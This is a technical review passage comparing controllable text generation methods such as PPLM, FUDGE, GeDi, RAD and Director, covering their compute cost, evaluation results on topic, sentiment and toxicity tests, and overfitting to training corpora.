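Yang and Klein timed PPLM and FUDGE on GPT-2 Medium with a Quadro RTX 6000 workstation GPU. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate 420 samples of 80 tokens, and PPLM took "a few hours". If that means two to five hours, PPLM was 8 to 20 times slower. The figure is rough, and it doesn't come from the run behind their quality scores, because Dathathri and colleagues provided the PPLM topic samples they scored.

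The 15 minutes also exclude FUDGE's preparation. Yang and Klein trained its classifiers on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2, about 24,000 times as many as the test required. They had to generate these texts only once, because the topic classifier accepts any list of words.

### Cheaper ways to score candidates

RAD scores every candidate token with a Transformer reward model, which stores its results for earlier tokens instead of rereading them. With 20 candidates at each step of a 100-token text, the model processes 20 · 100 = 2,000 tokens. Without stored results, it would process 20 · (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 101,000. FUDGE's topic classifier can't reuse all of its earlier results, because it reads in both directions and each new token changes the backward reading.

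*Reward-Augmented Decoding* estimates the number of operations RAD needs, rather than measuring its running time. The reward model, GPT-2 Small, needs about 0.17 billion operations per token, or 3.4 billion for 20 candidates. GPT-2 Large needs 1.42 billion, so adding RAD brings the total to 3.4 times that of the base model alone. For LLaMA 65B, which needs 129 billion, the total is only 1.03 times the base model's. With 50 candidates, the same calculation gives about 7 times for GPT-2 Large and 1.07 times for LLaMA 65B.

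The actual slowdown may be larger or smaller. A GPU can process many candidates in parallel, which helps explain why the LSTM that scored all 50,257 tokens was nearly as fast as GeDi. But RAD has to copy and store intermediate results for every candidate, and *Reward-Augmented Decoding* notes that this takes up GPU memory and slows generation.

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) eliminates the separate classifier by putting two output layers on the same Transformer. One produces the usual next-token probabilities. The other gives every token in the vocabulary a score between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the text will have the attribute if that token comes next. Director multiplies each token's probability by its score, as FUDGE does. A single pass computes both, so the only extra work is one more output layer.

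The drawback of this saving is that the base model doesn't stay fixed. Arora and colleagues train the classifier layer by alternating between ordinary text and labelled text, and they adjust the whole Transformer along with it. They also tested a version with a frozen base model. On a task that required safe replies to toxic messages, an external classifier rated 77.5% of the frozen version's replies safe, compared with 90.3% for the fully trained version and 60.7% for the unsteered model. On a second task, avoiding contradictions in conversation, the frozen version did almost as well as the fully trained one.

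Arora and colleagues measured the following times per reply, in seconds. PACER is a variant of FUDGE that also ranks the finished replies.

| | Safe replies | Avoiding contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| Director | 0.316 | 0.190 |
| Director, frozen base model | 0.523 | 0.238 |
| FUDGE | 1.988 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 3.726 | 7.561 |

FUDGE was about 9 times slower than the unsteered model on one task and 38 times slower on the other, but the set-up was unfavourable to it in two ways. Arora and colleagues replaced its small LSTM with a 300-million-parameter Transformer, although they scored only 10 candidates per step instead of 200. Their base model also has 22 layers that read the conversation once and only 2 that run for every new token. Generating an unsteered token therefore takes very little compute, and any added computation looks large by comparison.

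The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. The frozen version of Director performs the same operations per token as the full version, but it took 1.7 times as long on the first task. Differences in reply length could explain some of this gap, because the times are per reply.

With several attributes, Director's extra output layers become large. For hidden vectors of d numbers, a vocabulary of V tokens and K attributes, they have d · V · K parameters. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, reduce this number with a method called DASC. It gives every token a short vector of p numbers that represents the token's relation to the attributes, and all attributes share these vectors. A small layer for each attribute converts the model's hidden vector to the same length, and the product of the two vectors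 is the token's score. The total is

d · p · K + V · p

For thirteen attributes, Director would add 669 million parameters to GPT-2 Medium (d = 1,024, V = 50,257), nearly twice the size of the base model. DASC with p = 512 would add 33 million.

In their own test, Zhang and colleagues controlled thirteen attributes of Chinese dialogue with a base model of 116 million parameters. Director added 211 million parameters and achieved an average control accuracy of 94.1%. The smallest version of DASC added 16 million and achieved 92.6%.

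A method with fewer parameters may be only slightly faster at generating text. *ECO Decoding* reports times per token for all three methods on the same 176-million-parameter dialogue model, using an RTX 3090 GPU. When controlling emotion, FUDGE took 3.087 milliseconds, Director 1.143 and DASC 1.116, so DASC was only about 2% faster than Director. The entropy calculations that ECO Decoding adds to each method increased these times by 0.6% to 1.5%.

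### Why the timings don't combine

FUDGE took 2.7 times as long as Director in *ECO Decoding*, but 6 and 39 times as long in the two tests by Arora and colleagues. The papers use the same method names but different classifiers, base models and tasks. Absolute times vary even more. Unsteered GPT-2 XL needed 60 milliseconds per token on the V100, about 20 times as long as the much smaller dialogue model needed with FUDGE on a newer GPU.

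Batch size can also change the results, since a GPU takes much less time per token when it generates many texts at once. The 52-fold slowdown doesn't apply to PPLM's topic setting, which by default uses three updates instead of ten and so would need about a third of the arithmetic.

Most of these measurements come from researchers who were presenting a faster alternative and had little reason to optimise the slower method. Krause and colleagues and Yang and Klein timed PPLM, and Arora and colleagues timed FUDGE. The comparison in *ECO Decoding* is more neutral because ECO Decoding is an addition to all three methods timed, rather than a competitor to them. Lorandi and Belz later measured time and memory under shared conditions.

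Even so, these differences are too small to explain PPLM's disadvantage. PPLM needs far more operations than GeDi, and both teams that timed it found it many times slower than their own method. The evidence doesn't support a precise ranking of the weighted decoding methods.

### Training, memory and access

PPLM takes the least computation to prepare because its attribute model is either a word list or a very small classifier. Krause and colleagues trained GeDi in less than a day on a single GPU. PPLM therefore suits someone who wants a few texts with an unusual attribute, while GeDi's preparation is worthwhile for generating many texts.

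Memory use follows a different pattern. PPLM's attribute model takes up almost no memory, but the backward pass requires the GPU to keep intermediate results that ordinary generation can discard. GeDi, FUDGE and RAD need memory for a second model. *ECO Decoding* points out that GeDi and DExperts may need several extra models in memory when a system controls several attributes, although a single GeDi model can cover many topics. Director needs no second model, but the DASC comparison shows that its output layers can take up more memory than the base model.

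Steering a model through a company's API can be expensive even if the attribute model is small. To steer GPT-3, Krause and colleagues had to resend the whole text for every token generated. With a 100-token prompt and an 80-token reply, the 80 requests would contain 100 + 101 + … + 179 = 11,160 tokens in total, whereas an ordinary request sends the 100-token prompt once. If the company stores nothing between requests, or charges for every token it receives, resending the text can add far more than the 0.4% that GeDi adds in arithmetic. Director and PPLM can't work through such an API because they need the model's internal states.

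### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

The extra cost of fine-tuning is a single training run. Training takes a forward and a backward pass for each token, or about 6N operations, while generating a token takes 2N. Let D be the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats, and let s be the steering surcharge as a multiple of the base model's cost. Fine-tuning costs 6N · D once, and steering costs an extra 2N · s for every token. The two are equal after T generated tokens:

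T = (6N · D) / (2N · s) = 3D / s

For a fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens, this gives:

| Method and base model | Surcharge s | Break-even in tokens | In texts of 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM with ten updates, any base model | 30 | 1 million | 12,500 |
| RAD with 20 candidates, GPT-2 Large | 2.4 | 12.5 million | 157,000 |
| GeDi, GPT-2 Large | 0.85 | 35 million | 440,000 |
| RAD with 20 candidates, LLaMA 65B | 0.026 | 1.1 billion | 14 million |

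These figures leave out the training of the attribute model, which can change which method takes fewer operations. To reduce toxicity, RAD trains its reward model on 2 million comments for five epochs. At an assumed 50 tokens per comment, that is 500 million tokens and about 2.6 · 10¹⁷ operations. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on 10 million tokens takes about 4.3 · 10¹⁶, so fine-tuning would take fewer operations than RAD even before either generated any text. For LLaMA 65B, fine-tuning takes about 3.9 · 10¹⁸ operations, and including the reward model's training lowers the break-even point by only about 7%.

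The V100 timings allow a similar calculation. It assumes that GeDi's training took a full day, and that fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the same data would take 4.3 days because the model is 4.3 times as large. PPLM adds 3.056 seconds per token, so fine-tuning would save time after about 480 passages of 256 tokens. GeDi adds 0.035 seconds per token and takes a day to train, so fine-tuning would save time only after about 32,000 passages.

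The break-even point applies to each attribute and each base model separately. A company that offers 50 attributes would need 50 fine-tuning runs, and attributes that customers rarely request might never reach the break-even point.

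## Comparisons run by the methods' authors

The methods differ in how well they control text, though the break-even points above assume they don't. Most of the direct evidence comes from papers that introduced a method and tested it against older ones, and the new method usually did better. Later papers often reused the earlier prompts, and sometimes the earlier outputs, so readers can check how much a result depended on the choice of baseline or measure.

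### Weighted decoding against conditional training

*What makes a good conversation?* compared two existing methods for controlling a chatbot. Weighted decoding, in the form Hafez used, applies bonuses and penalties to single words. Conditional training fine-tunes the model with an extra input that gives the wanted level of the attribute. The base model was a small recurrent network, trained first on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on about 9,000 conversations between people who each played an assigned character. The researchers tried to control four attributes: repetition, the use of rare words, how closely a reply relates to the partner's last message, and how often the chatbot asks questions.

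Neither method could control all four attributes. Conditional training failed on repetition because the training conversations contained too few repetitive replies to learn from, and it learned only a weak link between a reply and the message before it. Weighted decoding could control both repetition and how closely a reply related to that message. Conditional training could control question-asking, setting the share of replies containing a question anywhere from 1.4% to 97.7%. Weighted decoding could not, because a bonus for question words produced replies such as "What???????", and a penalty also discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit".

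Both methods could make the chatbot use rarer words, and the effect of a strong weight in weighted decoding was clearest here. In one example, the partner says that they are studying law. With a weight of 3, the chatbot sensibly asked how long they had been studying. With a weight of 7, it wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and with a weight of 10 it produced a string of words from several languages. Conditional training covered a much narrower range of word rarity, but all its replies to this message were appropriate. The researchers conclude that weighted decoding risks going off-distribution when the weight is too strong, whereas conditional training mostly gives well-formed text. The weight at which replies turned into nonsense also differed between messages, which makes sense because a fixed bonus multiplies a word's odds by the same factor whether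 or not the word fits the sentence.

For the human evaluation, crowdworkers chatted with one of 28 versions of the model for six turns and then rated the conversation, mostly on scales from 1 to 4. More than 100 people rated each version. Moderate weights did well. Penalising repetition through weighted decoding improved every rated quality and brought all of them except humanness close to the level of human partners. A weight of 4 for rare words made the chatbot even more engaging, but less fluent and less sensible. Conditional training at a similar level of word rarity had the same effects, but smaller.

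In a separate test, people chose the more interesting of two conversations, one of them from the version that controlled only repetition. They preferred weighted decoding for rare words to that version in 75.5% of cases with a weight of 4 and in 84.1% with a weight of 6, compared with 56.2% for conditional training. No weight for relatedness did better than leaving it uncontrolled. The researchers had picked a weight of 5 as promising after reading 100 examples themselves, but it lowered the crowdworkers' rating for making sense from 3.70 to 3.41.

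The most engaging version used conditional training to control question-asking and weighted decoding to reduce repetition. It scored 3.1 out of 4, the same as the winner of a 2018 chatbot competition, although the winner had trained on about twelve times as much text.

### Gradients, ranking and weighted decoding in the PPLM paper

PPLM has two sources of control, the gradient updates and the ranking of several finished passages. Dathathri and colleagues measured their effects separately by running GPT-2 with neither, each alone, and both. Each variant generated 420 passages for the topic test (three for each combination of 7 topics and 20 openings) and 90 for the sentiment test (three for each combination of 2 sentiments and 15 openings). Three of nine annotators compared each pair of passages without knowing which variant had generated which. They marked the passage that better showed the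 intended topic or sentiment, or answered "both" or "neither", and the majority answer was used. The annotators also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5.

| | On topic | Fluency, topics | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
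| Gradients and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 | 18.9% | 3.67 |

The paper's prose swaps the first two topic figures, but its results for individual topics agree with the table.

Almost all of the control over topics came from the gradients. For sentiment, ranking alone and gradients alone each added about 20 percentage points. Together they added 54, more than the sum of the two, probably because the gradients made suitable passages common enough for the ranking to have several to choose from. The gradients also lowered fluency by 0.75 points in the sentiment test. Ranking restored two thirds of that, perhaps because PPLM discards repetitive passages before it ranks the rest.

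The figures for weighted decoding come from a separate round in which annotators compared it with full PPLM. A passage's rating depends partly on what it appears next to. Full PPLM's sentiment score was 73.7% against its own variants, 70.0% against CTRL and 61.1% against weighted decoding. The fair comparison is therefore within the separate round, where weighted decoding scored 35.7% to full PPLM's 47.8% on topics, and 18.9% to 61.1% on sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues take the results to show that shifting a model's internal state works better than reweighting its output.

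That conclusion is too general, because both forms of weighted decoding in the test were weak. For topics, the baseline multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11, equivalent to adding 2.4 to its logit, and sampled from the top five tokens. When Yang and Klein later tried a bonus of 2 on their fantasy list, it had almost no effect. Even so, weighted decoding scored higher than full PPLM did in the main test on the legal topic (63.3% against 40.6%) and the military topic (33.3% against 27.2%). On space, it scored 10.0% against PPLM's 45.0%. GPT-2 learned from web pages, where words such as "court" are common, so a modest bonus may often be enough to make the model use them.

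The sentiment baseline multiplied each token's probability by the score from PPLM's own classifier, with no control-strength parameter. It had no visible effect. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 18.9% of the texts, against 19.3% without steering, and an external classifier detected it in 52.2% in both cases.

A likely explanation is that the classifier averages hidden vectors over the whole text. In a passage of 50 tokens, the newest token contributes a fiftieth of the average, so all the candidates get nearly the same score. Gradient updates aren't affected in the same way, because with γ = 1, PPLM's setting for sentiment, each step has the same length however weakly the score responds. Weighted decoding could compensate with a large exponent, such as GeDi's 30, but this baseline didn't use one.

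Full PPLM also chose its passages from batches of ten, while the weighted decoding baseline apparently had no ranking step. Without ranking, gradients still scored 39.6% on sentiment, about twice the baseline's score, although that figure comes from a different round.

Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM with two trained models. CTRL performed about as well as PPLM. Its passages were on topic 50.0% of the time, against 56.0% for PPLM, and had the intended sentiment 76.7% of the time, against 70.0%. The sentiment comparison used only 30 passages from CTRL, too few to separate the two. The other model was a GPT-2 that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned with human feedback to write positive text. Its score is 13.3% in the main table and 26.7% in the detailed table. The lower figure looks like an average over two sentiments, although the model was built for only one. PPLM scored 84.4%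 in that round, higher than both figures.

### FUDGE against PPLM

Two years later, the ranking of the two families reversed. Yang and Klein repeated the topic test with the same seven topics, 20 openings and 420 passages per method. They measured success automatically by counting the words in each passage that were related to the topic but not on its word list. Three crowdworkers also read each of 420 pairs of passages, with one passage from FUDGE and one from another method.

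| | Related words per passage | Grammar score | On topic, human judges | FUDGE in the same round | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 16% | 78% | 4.11 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 24% | 76% | 3.95 |
| Word bonus | 0.14 | 0.59 | 49% | 75% | 2.50 |
| PPLM, no ranking | 0.48 | 0.78 | 45% | 74% | 4.05 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.79 | | | 4.16 to 4.30 |

FUDGE's lead over PPLM is narrow on the automatic measure (p = 0.04) and wide in the human ratings.

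PPLM did about as well as before. The crowdworkers found 45% of its passages on topic, and the annotators in the earlier study had found 46.9% for the same version without ranking. The figures should be close, because Yang and Klein scored passages supplied by PPLM's developers. Dathathri and colleagues had shown that PPLM beat a crude word bonus. Yang and Klein compared it with FUDGE, which looks ahead with a predictor trained on 10 million texts, while PPLM's word list scores only the next token. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, and the second compares attribute models as much as ways of steering.

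The results for Yang and Klein's own word bonus depend heavily on the measure. The bonus added 4 to the logit of each listed word, considerably more than the one in the PPLM paper. Human judges found 49% of its passages on topic, slightly more than for PPLM in a different round of judging. But the passages were repetitive, which lowered their fluency score to 2.50, and they scored below unsteered GPT-2 on the automatic measure, which ignores the listed words.

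Text written with the word bonus had a perplexity of 33.8 under GPT, GPT-2's predecessor, which was better than the 37.1 of unsteered text and so did not reveal the problem. The same passages had a perplexity of 7,802 under Transformer-XL, another language model. FUDGE had a lower perplexity than PPLM under GPT (40.7 against 43.1) but a higher one under Transformer-XL (42.8 against 38.7), so these figures don't show which method produces more fluent text.

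A poetry test on Shakespeare's couplets checked metre, rhyme and sentence ending. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-2 21% of the time, and PPLM never. The automatic check passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, because it rejects loose rhymes, dropped syllables and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary.

PPLM's score of zero is weak evidence about gradient-based control, because its classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and no method can steer towards a rhyme that its attribute model fails to recognise. Yang and Klein gave PPLM classifiers for the same three properties, but these had to work from GPT-2's last hidden vectors, whereas FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself as input. They suspect that information about sound is hard to extract from the hidden vectors.

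The internal design of FUDGE's predictors seems to matter less. When Yang and Klein used a simpler, more uniform design, couplet success fell only to 39%, and the number of related words in the topic test rose slightly, to 0.62.

A clean comparison would give gradient-based control and weighted decoding the same attribute model. The sentiment baseline in the PPLM paper did this, and gradient-based control performed better. However, Dathathri and colleagues had trained that classifier on whole sentences, while FUDGE's is trained on prefixes. Neither the PPLM paper nor the FUDGE paper tested gradients through a predictor trained on prefixes.

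### Detoxification on RealToxicityPrompts

Removing toxic language became the standard test after the release of RealToxicityPrompts in 2020. This dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening and a continuation. A language model continues the openings, and the Perspective API, Google's online toxicity classifier, scores the model's continuations from 0 to 1. Researchers usually generate several continuations per opening and report two numbers. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score for each opening, averaged over all openings. The toxic rate is the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

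Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on toxicity before this dataset existed. The share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6% with opening strings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist text. With three ordinary openings naming ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 10% to 6% for one and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third. PPLM's later results are closer to those for the ordinary openings than to those for the optimised strings.

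Krause and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, generating ten continuations for each. For non-toxic openings, the toxic rate was 25% without steering, 15% with PPLM and 4% with GeDi. Neither method helped much when the opening was already toxic, where the rate was 98% without steering, 94% with PPLM and 89% with GeDi.

They also asked people to judge continuations of 100 openings that looked harmless but tended to draw toxic text from GPT-2. When the model sampled its tokens, the judges called 49% of the unsteered texts toxic, 30% of PPLM's and 16% of GeDi's. When it always took the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition, the figures were 60% without steering, 28% for PPLM and 27% for GeDi. GeDi's advantage in this test thus came from the less probable tokens that sampling sometimes picks.

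Liu, Sap and colleagues set up the version of the test that most later papers copied, in which GPT-2 Large generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic openings. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the openings because it was slow. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* added RAD to this comparison in 2023 and rescored the older methods' outputs with the then-current version of the Perspective API. The next table combines the results of the two papers. The fine-tuned model is GPT-2 after further training on the least toxic 2% of a large collection of web documents.

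| | Toxic rate, 2021 scores | Toxic rate, 2023 scores | Average maximum toxicity, 2023 | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.7% | 0.384 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 24.0% | 0.376 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Large | 36.0% | 9.3% | 0.270 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 5.5% | 0.242 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 2.1% | 0.201 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
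| RAD, 20 candidates, β = 30 | | 2.6% | 0.211 | 12.7 | 0.81 |
| RAD, 20 candidates, β = 100 | | 0.5% | 0.148 | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| RAD, 50 candidates, β = 100 | | 0.4% | 0.146 | 19.0 | 0.84 |

PPLM hardly reduced toxicity, while GeDi and DExperts reduced it more than fine-tuning did. The methods rank in the same order in both toxic-rate columns.

The numbers differ, however, because the classifier changed. Google retrains it from time to time, often without an announcement. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the original dataset and found 11,676 toxic openings, compared with 21,744 in the published scores. On the same version of the classifier, DExperts is slightly better than RAD at β = 30, with 2.1% against 2.6%. Comparing RAD's 2.6% with the 12.8% in the DExperts paper would make RAD look five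 times as good.

Rescoring doesn't affect every method equally. Pozzobon and colleagues also applied the newer classifier to the published outputs of PPLM, GeDi, DExperts, the fine-tuned model and a later method called UDDIA. Most kept their relative positions, but the fine-tuned model looked better than before and UDDIA looked worse, even though its results were only a few months old.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* also lists two models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, PPO and Quark, with toxic rates of 4.4% and 3.5%. Both used Perspective API scores as their training signal, so the paper kept their older published results instead of rescoring them. RAD's lower rates therefore don't show that it is less toxic than these two.

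The perplexity column is even less uniform. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* lists 11.3 for unsteered GPT-2 Large instead of the earlier 25.5, but leaves the figures for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts unchanged. Different sampling is the most likely cause. DExperts and the methods tested with it sampled from the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of 0.9, while RAD sampled from the top 20 or 50, and a shorter list of candidates gives more predictable text. At β = 10, RAD's own perplexity was 12.5 with 20 candidates and 16.9 with 50. The perplexities of 13.7 for RAD and 32.4 for DExperts therefore do not show that RAD writes more fluently.

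Comparisons within one set-up are more reliable. DExperts raised perplexity by 27% over unsteered GPT-2, and GeDi more than doubled it. For RAD with 20 candidates, increasing β from 10 to 100 cut the toxic rate from 7.6% to 0.5% while raising perplexity by only 9%. At β = 300, the rate was 0.1%, but perplexity reached 20.0 and Dist-2 fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

GeDi's perplexity is high, but people in Krause and colleagues' test rated its sampled text about as fluent (4.07) as unsteered text (4.10).

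The human evaluation of DExperts also shows a smaller effect than the toxic rates suggest. Judges compared single continuations, and Liu, Sap and colleagues report that DExperts was the less toxic of the two 10% more often than GPT-2 was, with equal fluency. The toxic rate exaggerates the difference a reader would notice because it counts the worst of 25 attempts. If every continuation is toxic with probability p, the rate for n attempts is

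1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rate of 52.0% in 25 attempts then corresponds to p = 2.9%, and 12.8% to 0.5%. Most pairs contain no toxic text, so the judges have little basis for choosing between the two texts.

The same formula allows a rough comparison of the GeDi and DExperts papers, which used 10 and 25 attempts. For unsteered text, a rate of 25% in 10 attempts becomes 51% in 25, almost exactly what Liu, Sap and colleagues measured. GeDi's 4% becomes 10%, but they measured 21.7%, and PPLM's 15% becomes 33%, but they measured 51.8%. The converted figures should be too high, if anything, because some openings are riskier than others. Both methods therefore did much worse in the DExperts paper than in the GeDi paper.

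The step size may explain PPLM's result, since Krause and colleagues had retuned it for GPT-2 XL. It can't explain GeDi's result, because Liu, Sap and colleagues used the released GeDi model with its recommended settings. The papers also used different base models and samples of openings. Whatever the cause, GeDi's 4% and DExperts' 12.8% can't be ranked against each other.

The papers on both newer methods also report results for other base models. DExperts reduced the toxic rate of GPT-3 Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model on offer, from 51.5% to 11.1% on the 2021 scores, about as much as for GPT-2. RAD had less effect on LLaMA. At β = 100 with 20 candidates, the toxic rate of LLaMA 65B fell from 21.5% to 8.1%, compared with 0.5% for GPT-2 Large. At β = 500 it fell to 1.9%, but perplexity had risen from 10.4 to 28.6 and Dist-2 had fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. LLaMA 7B, the smallest version, had nearly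 the same toxic rates as the largest at every setting. The size of the base model therefore does not explain RAD's weaker effect on LLaMA, which is consistent with the paper's suggestion that the mismatch in tokenisation may distort the rewards.

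## Tests outside the training domain: overfitting

Attribute models are usually trained on film reviews or online comments, but people also want to use them to steer stories, translations and conversations. Researchers call several of the resulting failures overfitting, although the causes differ.

A generator fine-tuned on a small corpus can copy the subject and style of that corpus along with the attribute. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models*, call this problem corpus overfitting. An attribute model can learn features that accompany a label in its training data but have nothing to do with the attribute. Generation can also exploit an attribute model's errors, producing text that scores high but lacks the attribute.

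| | Copying the corpus | Accidental cues | Exploited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labelled text | Directly exposed | Exposed, because labels decide which texts it imitates | Not exposed, unless training maximises a score |
| PPLM with a word list | Not exposed | Not exposed, because it has no labels | Exposed: it can repeat the listed words |
| PPLM with a classifier | Only through the classifier | Exposed | Exposed, including in internal states that ordinary text never produces |
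| Weighted decoding with a trained attribute model | Only through the attribute model | Exposed | Exposed, but only among the base model's candidate tokens |

Gradient-based control follows anything that raises the classifier's score, including the classifier's mistakes, so it could overfit small training sets more than weighted decoding does. But PPLM's classifier has only about 1,000 parameters per attribute and so can't memorise much, whereas GeDi fine-tunes a language model with 345 million parameters. For harder attributes, PPLM's classifier may learn too little. Krause and colleagues found that it struggled to tell whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which GeDi's model nearly matched BERT, a widely used Transformer for classification.

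### The same model as writer and as guide

Krause and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates overfitting to the training corpus. They fine-tuned a class-conditional model on IMDb film reviews and used it both to write text directly and to guide GPT-2 XL as part of GeDi. The prompts were 50 book chapter openings, each at least 150 characters long. Three annotators rated every continuation from 1 to 5 for positivity, fluency and resemblance to a book, and noted whether it looked like a film review or an Amazon review.

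They judged that 61% of the texts generated directly by the class-conditional model resembled film reviews. For CTRL, which used its codes for Amazon reviews, 27% resembled Amazon reviews. The share was below 5% for every other model, including GeDi and PPLM. The models generated the text rated below by always taking the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition.

| | Positivity, positive target | Positivity, negative target | Book-like, positive target | Book-like, negative target |
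|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 XL | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| GeDi | 3.73 | 2.15 | 4.18 | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 3.70 | 2.57 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| Class-conditional model, writing directly | 3.13 | 2.30 | 3.18 | 2.70 |
| CTRL | 2.85 | 2.87 | 3.76 | 3.59 |

The class-conditional model had the same weights in both roles, so the difference must come from how it was used. When it generated text directly, the text was also no more positive than unsteered GPT-2's. CTRL's two sentiment codes made no difference to the tone of book text.

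PPLM's texts were slightly more book-like than GeDi's, both here and with token sampling. However, GeDi had stronger control over negative sentiment and, with sampling, over positive sentiment too. The attribute models also learned from different film reviews, GeDi's from IMDb and PPLM's from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The experiment therefore shows that both methods avoid corpus overfitting on this task, but not which avoids it better.

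Krause and colleagues also tested topics that the labels didn't cover. They trained four models on news articles, each without one of the dataset's four topics, then requested the missing topic by name. When the missing topic was sports, a separate classifier detected it in 62% of GeDi's texts, compared with 12% when the class-conditional model generated text directly and 6% for unsteered GPT-2. For world news, the figures were only 30%, 28% and 22%. For science, they were 84%, 50% and 68%, so direct generation did worse than unsteered GPT-2.

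### Formal translations that lose the meaning

Translation makes corpus overfitting easier to measure, because a translation has to keep the meaning of its source. Yang and Klein had systems translate transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into formal English. They trained FUDGE's formality classifier on English sentences about entertainment and music. The comparison system translated the Spanish into English, then passed the result to a style-transfer model that they had fine-tuned on the same sentences to make informal text formal.

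A classifier trained on a different subject, family and relationships, measured formality. The main measure of quality was BLEU, a standard measure of the overlap between a translation and human reference translations. The translation model was tested both as released and after further training on the original, informal English translations of the conversations.

| | BLEU, original model | BLEU, further trained | Formality, original model | Formality, further trained |
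|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation alone | 16.98 | 22.03 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Translation and style transfer | 7.87 | 9.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 22.18 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| PPLM | | 21.94 | | 0.40 |

The style-transfer model achieved almost perfect formality but lost more than half of its BLEU score. Yang and Klein attribute this to overfitting, explaining that the model had learned what formal sentences about entertainment look like and rewrote the conversations to match. The model would have ranked first on the formality classifier alone.

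FUDGE kept the meaning, but it also changed much less. It raised formality by 0.06 or 0.07, often just by correcting punctuation or capital letters, so the test doesn't show that FUDGE could reach 0.96 without similar damage. Yang and Klein didn't try a higher control strength.

PPLM had no measurable effect on formality. It made some sensible changes, such as replacing "hard" with "difficult", but occasionally introduced repetition. This is weak evidence of overfitting, since its classifier had to learn from machine-translated Spanish and steering did not increase formality.

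Fine-tuning can also amplify flaws in a corpus that closely matches the base model. For their topic test, Yang and Klein fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that GPT-2 had generated, to avoid a change of style. The fine-tuned model was more repetitive than unsteered GPT-2. They suggest that text from language models is already more repetitive than human writing, and that training on it made this worse.

### Measuring resemblance to the corpus

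Liu, Wang and colleagues measured corpus overfitting with a BERT classifier trained to distinguish 30,000 sentences generated by GPT-2 from 10,000 samples of the corpus used for steering. Corpus resemblance is the average probability this classifier gives that a steered text belongs to the corpus. They used film reviews for sentiment and news articles for topics, with the same openings as in the PPLM paper. Gemini in the table is their weighted decoding method, and the FUDGE results come from their own implementation.

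| | Sentiment accuracy | Resemblance to film reviews | Topic accuracy | Resemblance to news corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| PPLM | 63.9% | 1.3% | | |
| GeDi | 95.2% | 5.5% | 98.1% | 65.3% |
| FUDGE | 70.9% | 1.2% | 85.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 98.7% | 10.4% | 99.6% | 27.9% |

The sentiment results agree with those of the book experiment, and human judges confirmed them. The judges rated the fine-tuned model's resemblance to film reviews at 3.63 out of 5 and rated no steered model above 1.96.

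On topics, however, GeDi resembled the news corpus almost as much as the fine-tuned model did. Some resemblance is unavoidable, because a text about sport will share something with sports news, but a version of Gemini with simpler sampling reached 99.2% topic accuracy with a resemblance of only 12.7%. Poor fluency doesn't explain GeDi's result either, because its perplexity was about 76 on both tasks, yet it resembled the corpus much less on sentiment. The difference may be because GeDi's contrast removes only what the two classes share. Positive and negative film reviews have the same subject, while sports and business articles also differ in names, phrasing and format.

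Guiding generation with an attribute model doesn't guarantee protection from overfitting to the training corpus. FUDGE and GeDi, both weighted decoding methods, differed far more from each other on topics than PPLM and FUDGE did on sentiment.

### The gap between training and use

Liu, Wang and colleagues also describe a mismatch between training and use. An attribute classifier is trained on human-written reviews or news, but during generation it has to score unfinished text by GPT-2. Its training data may contain nothing similar, so high accuracy on held-out reviews doesn't guarantee useful scores.

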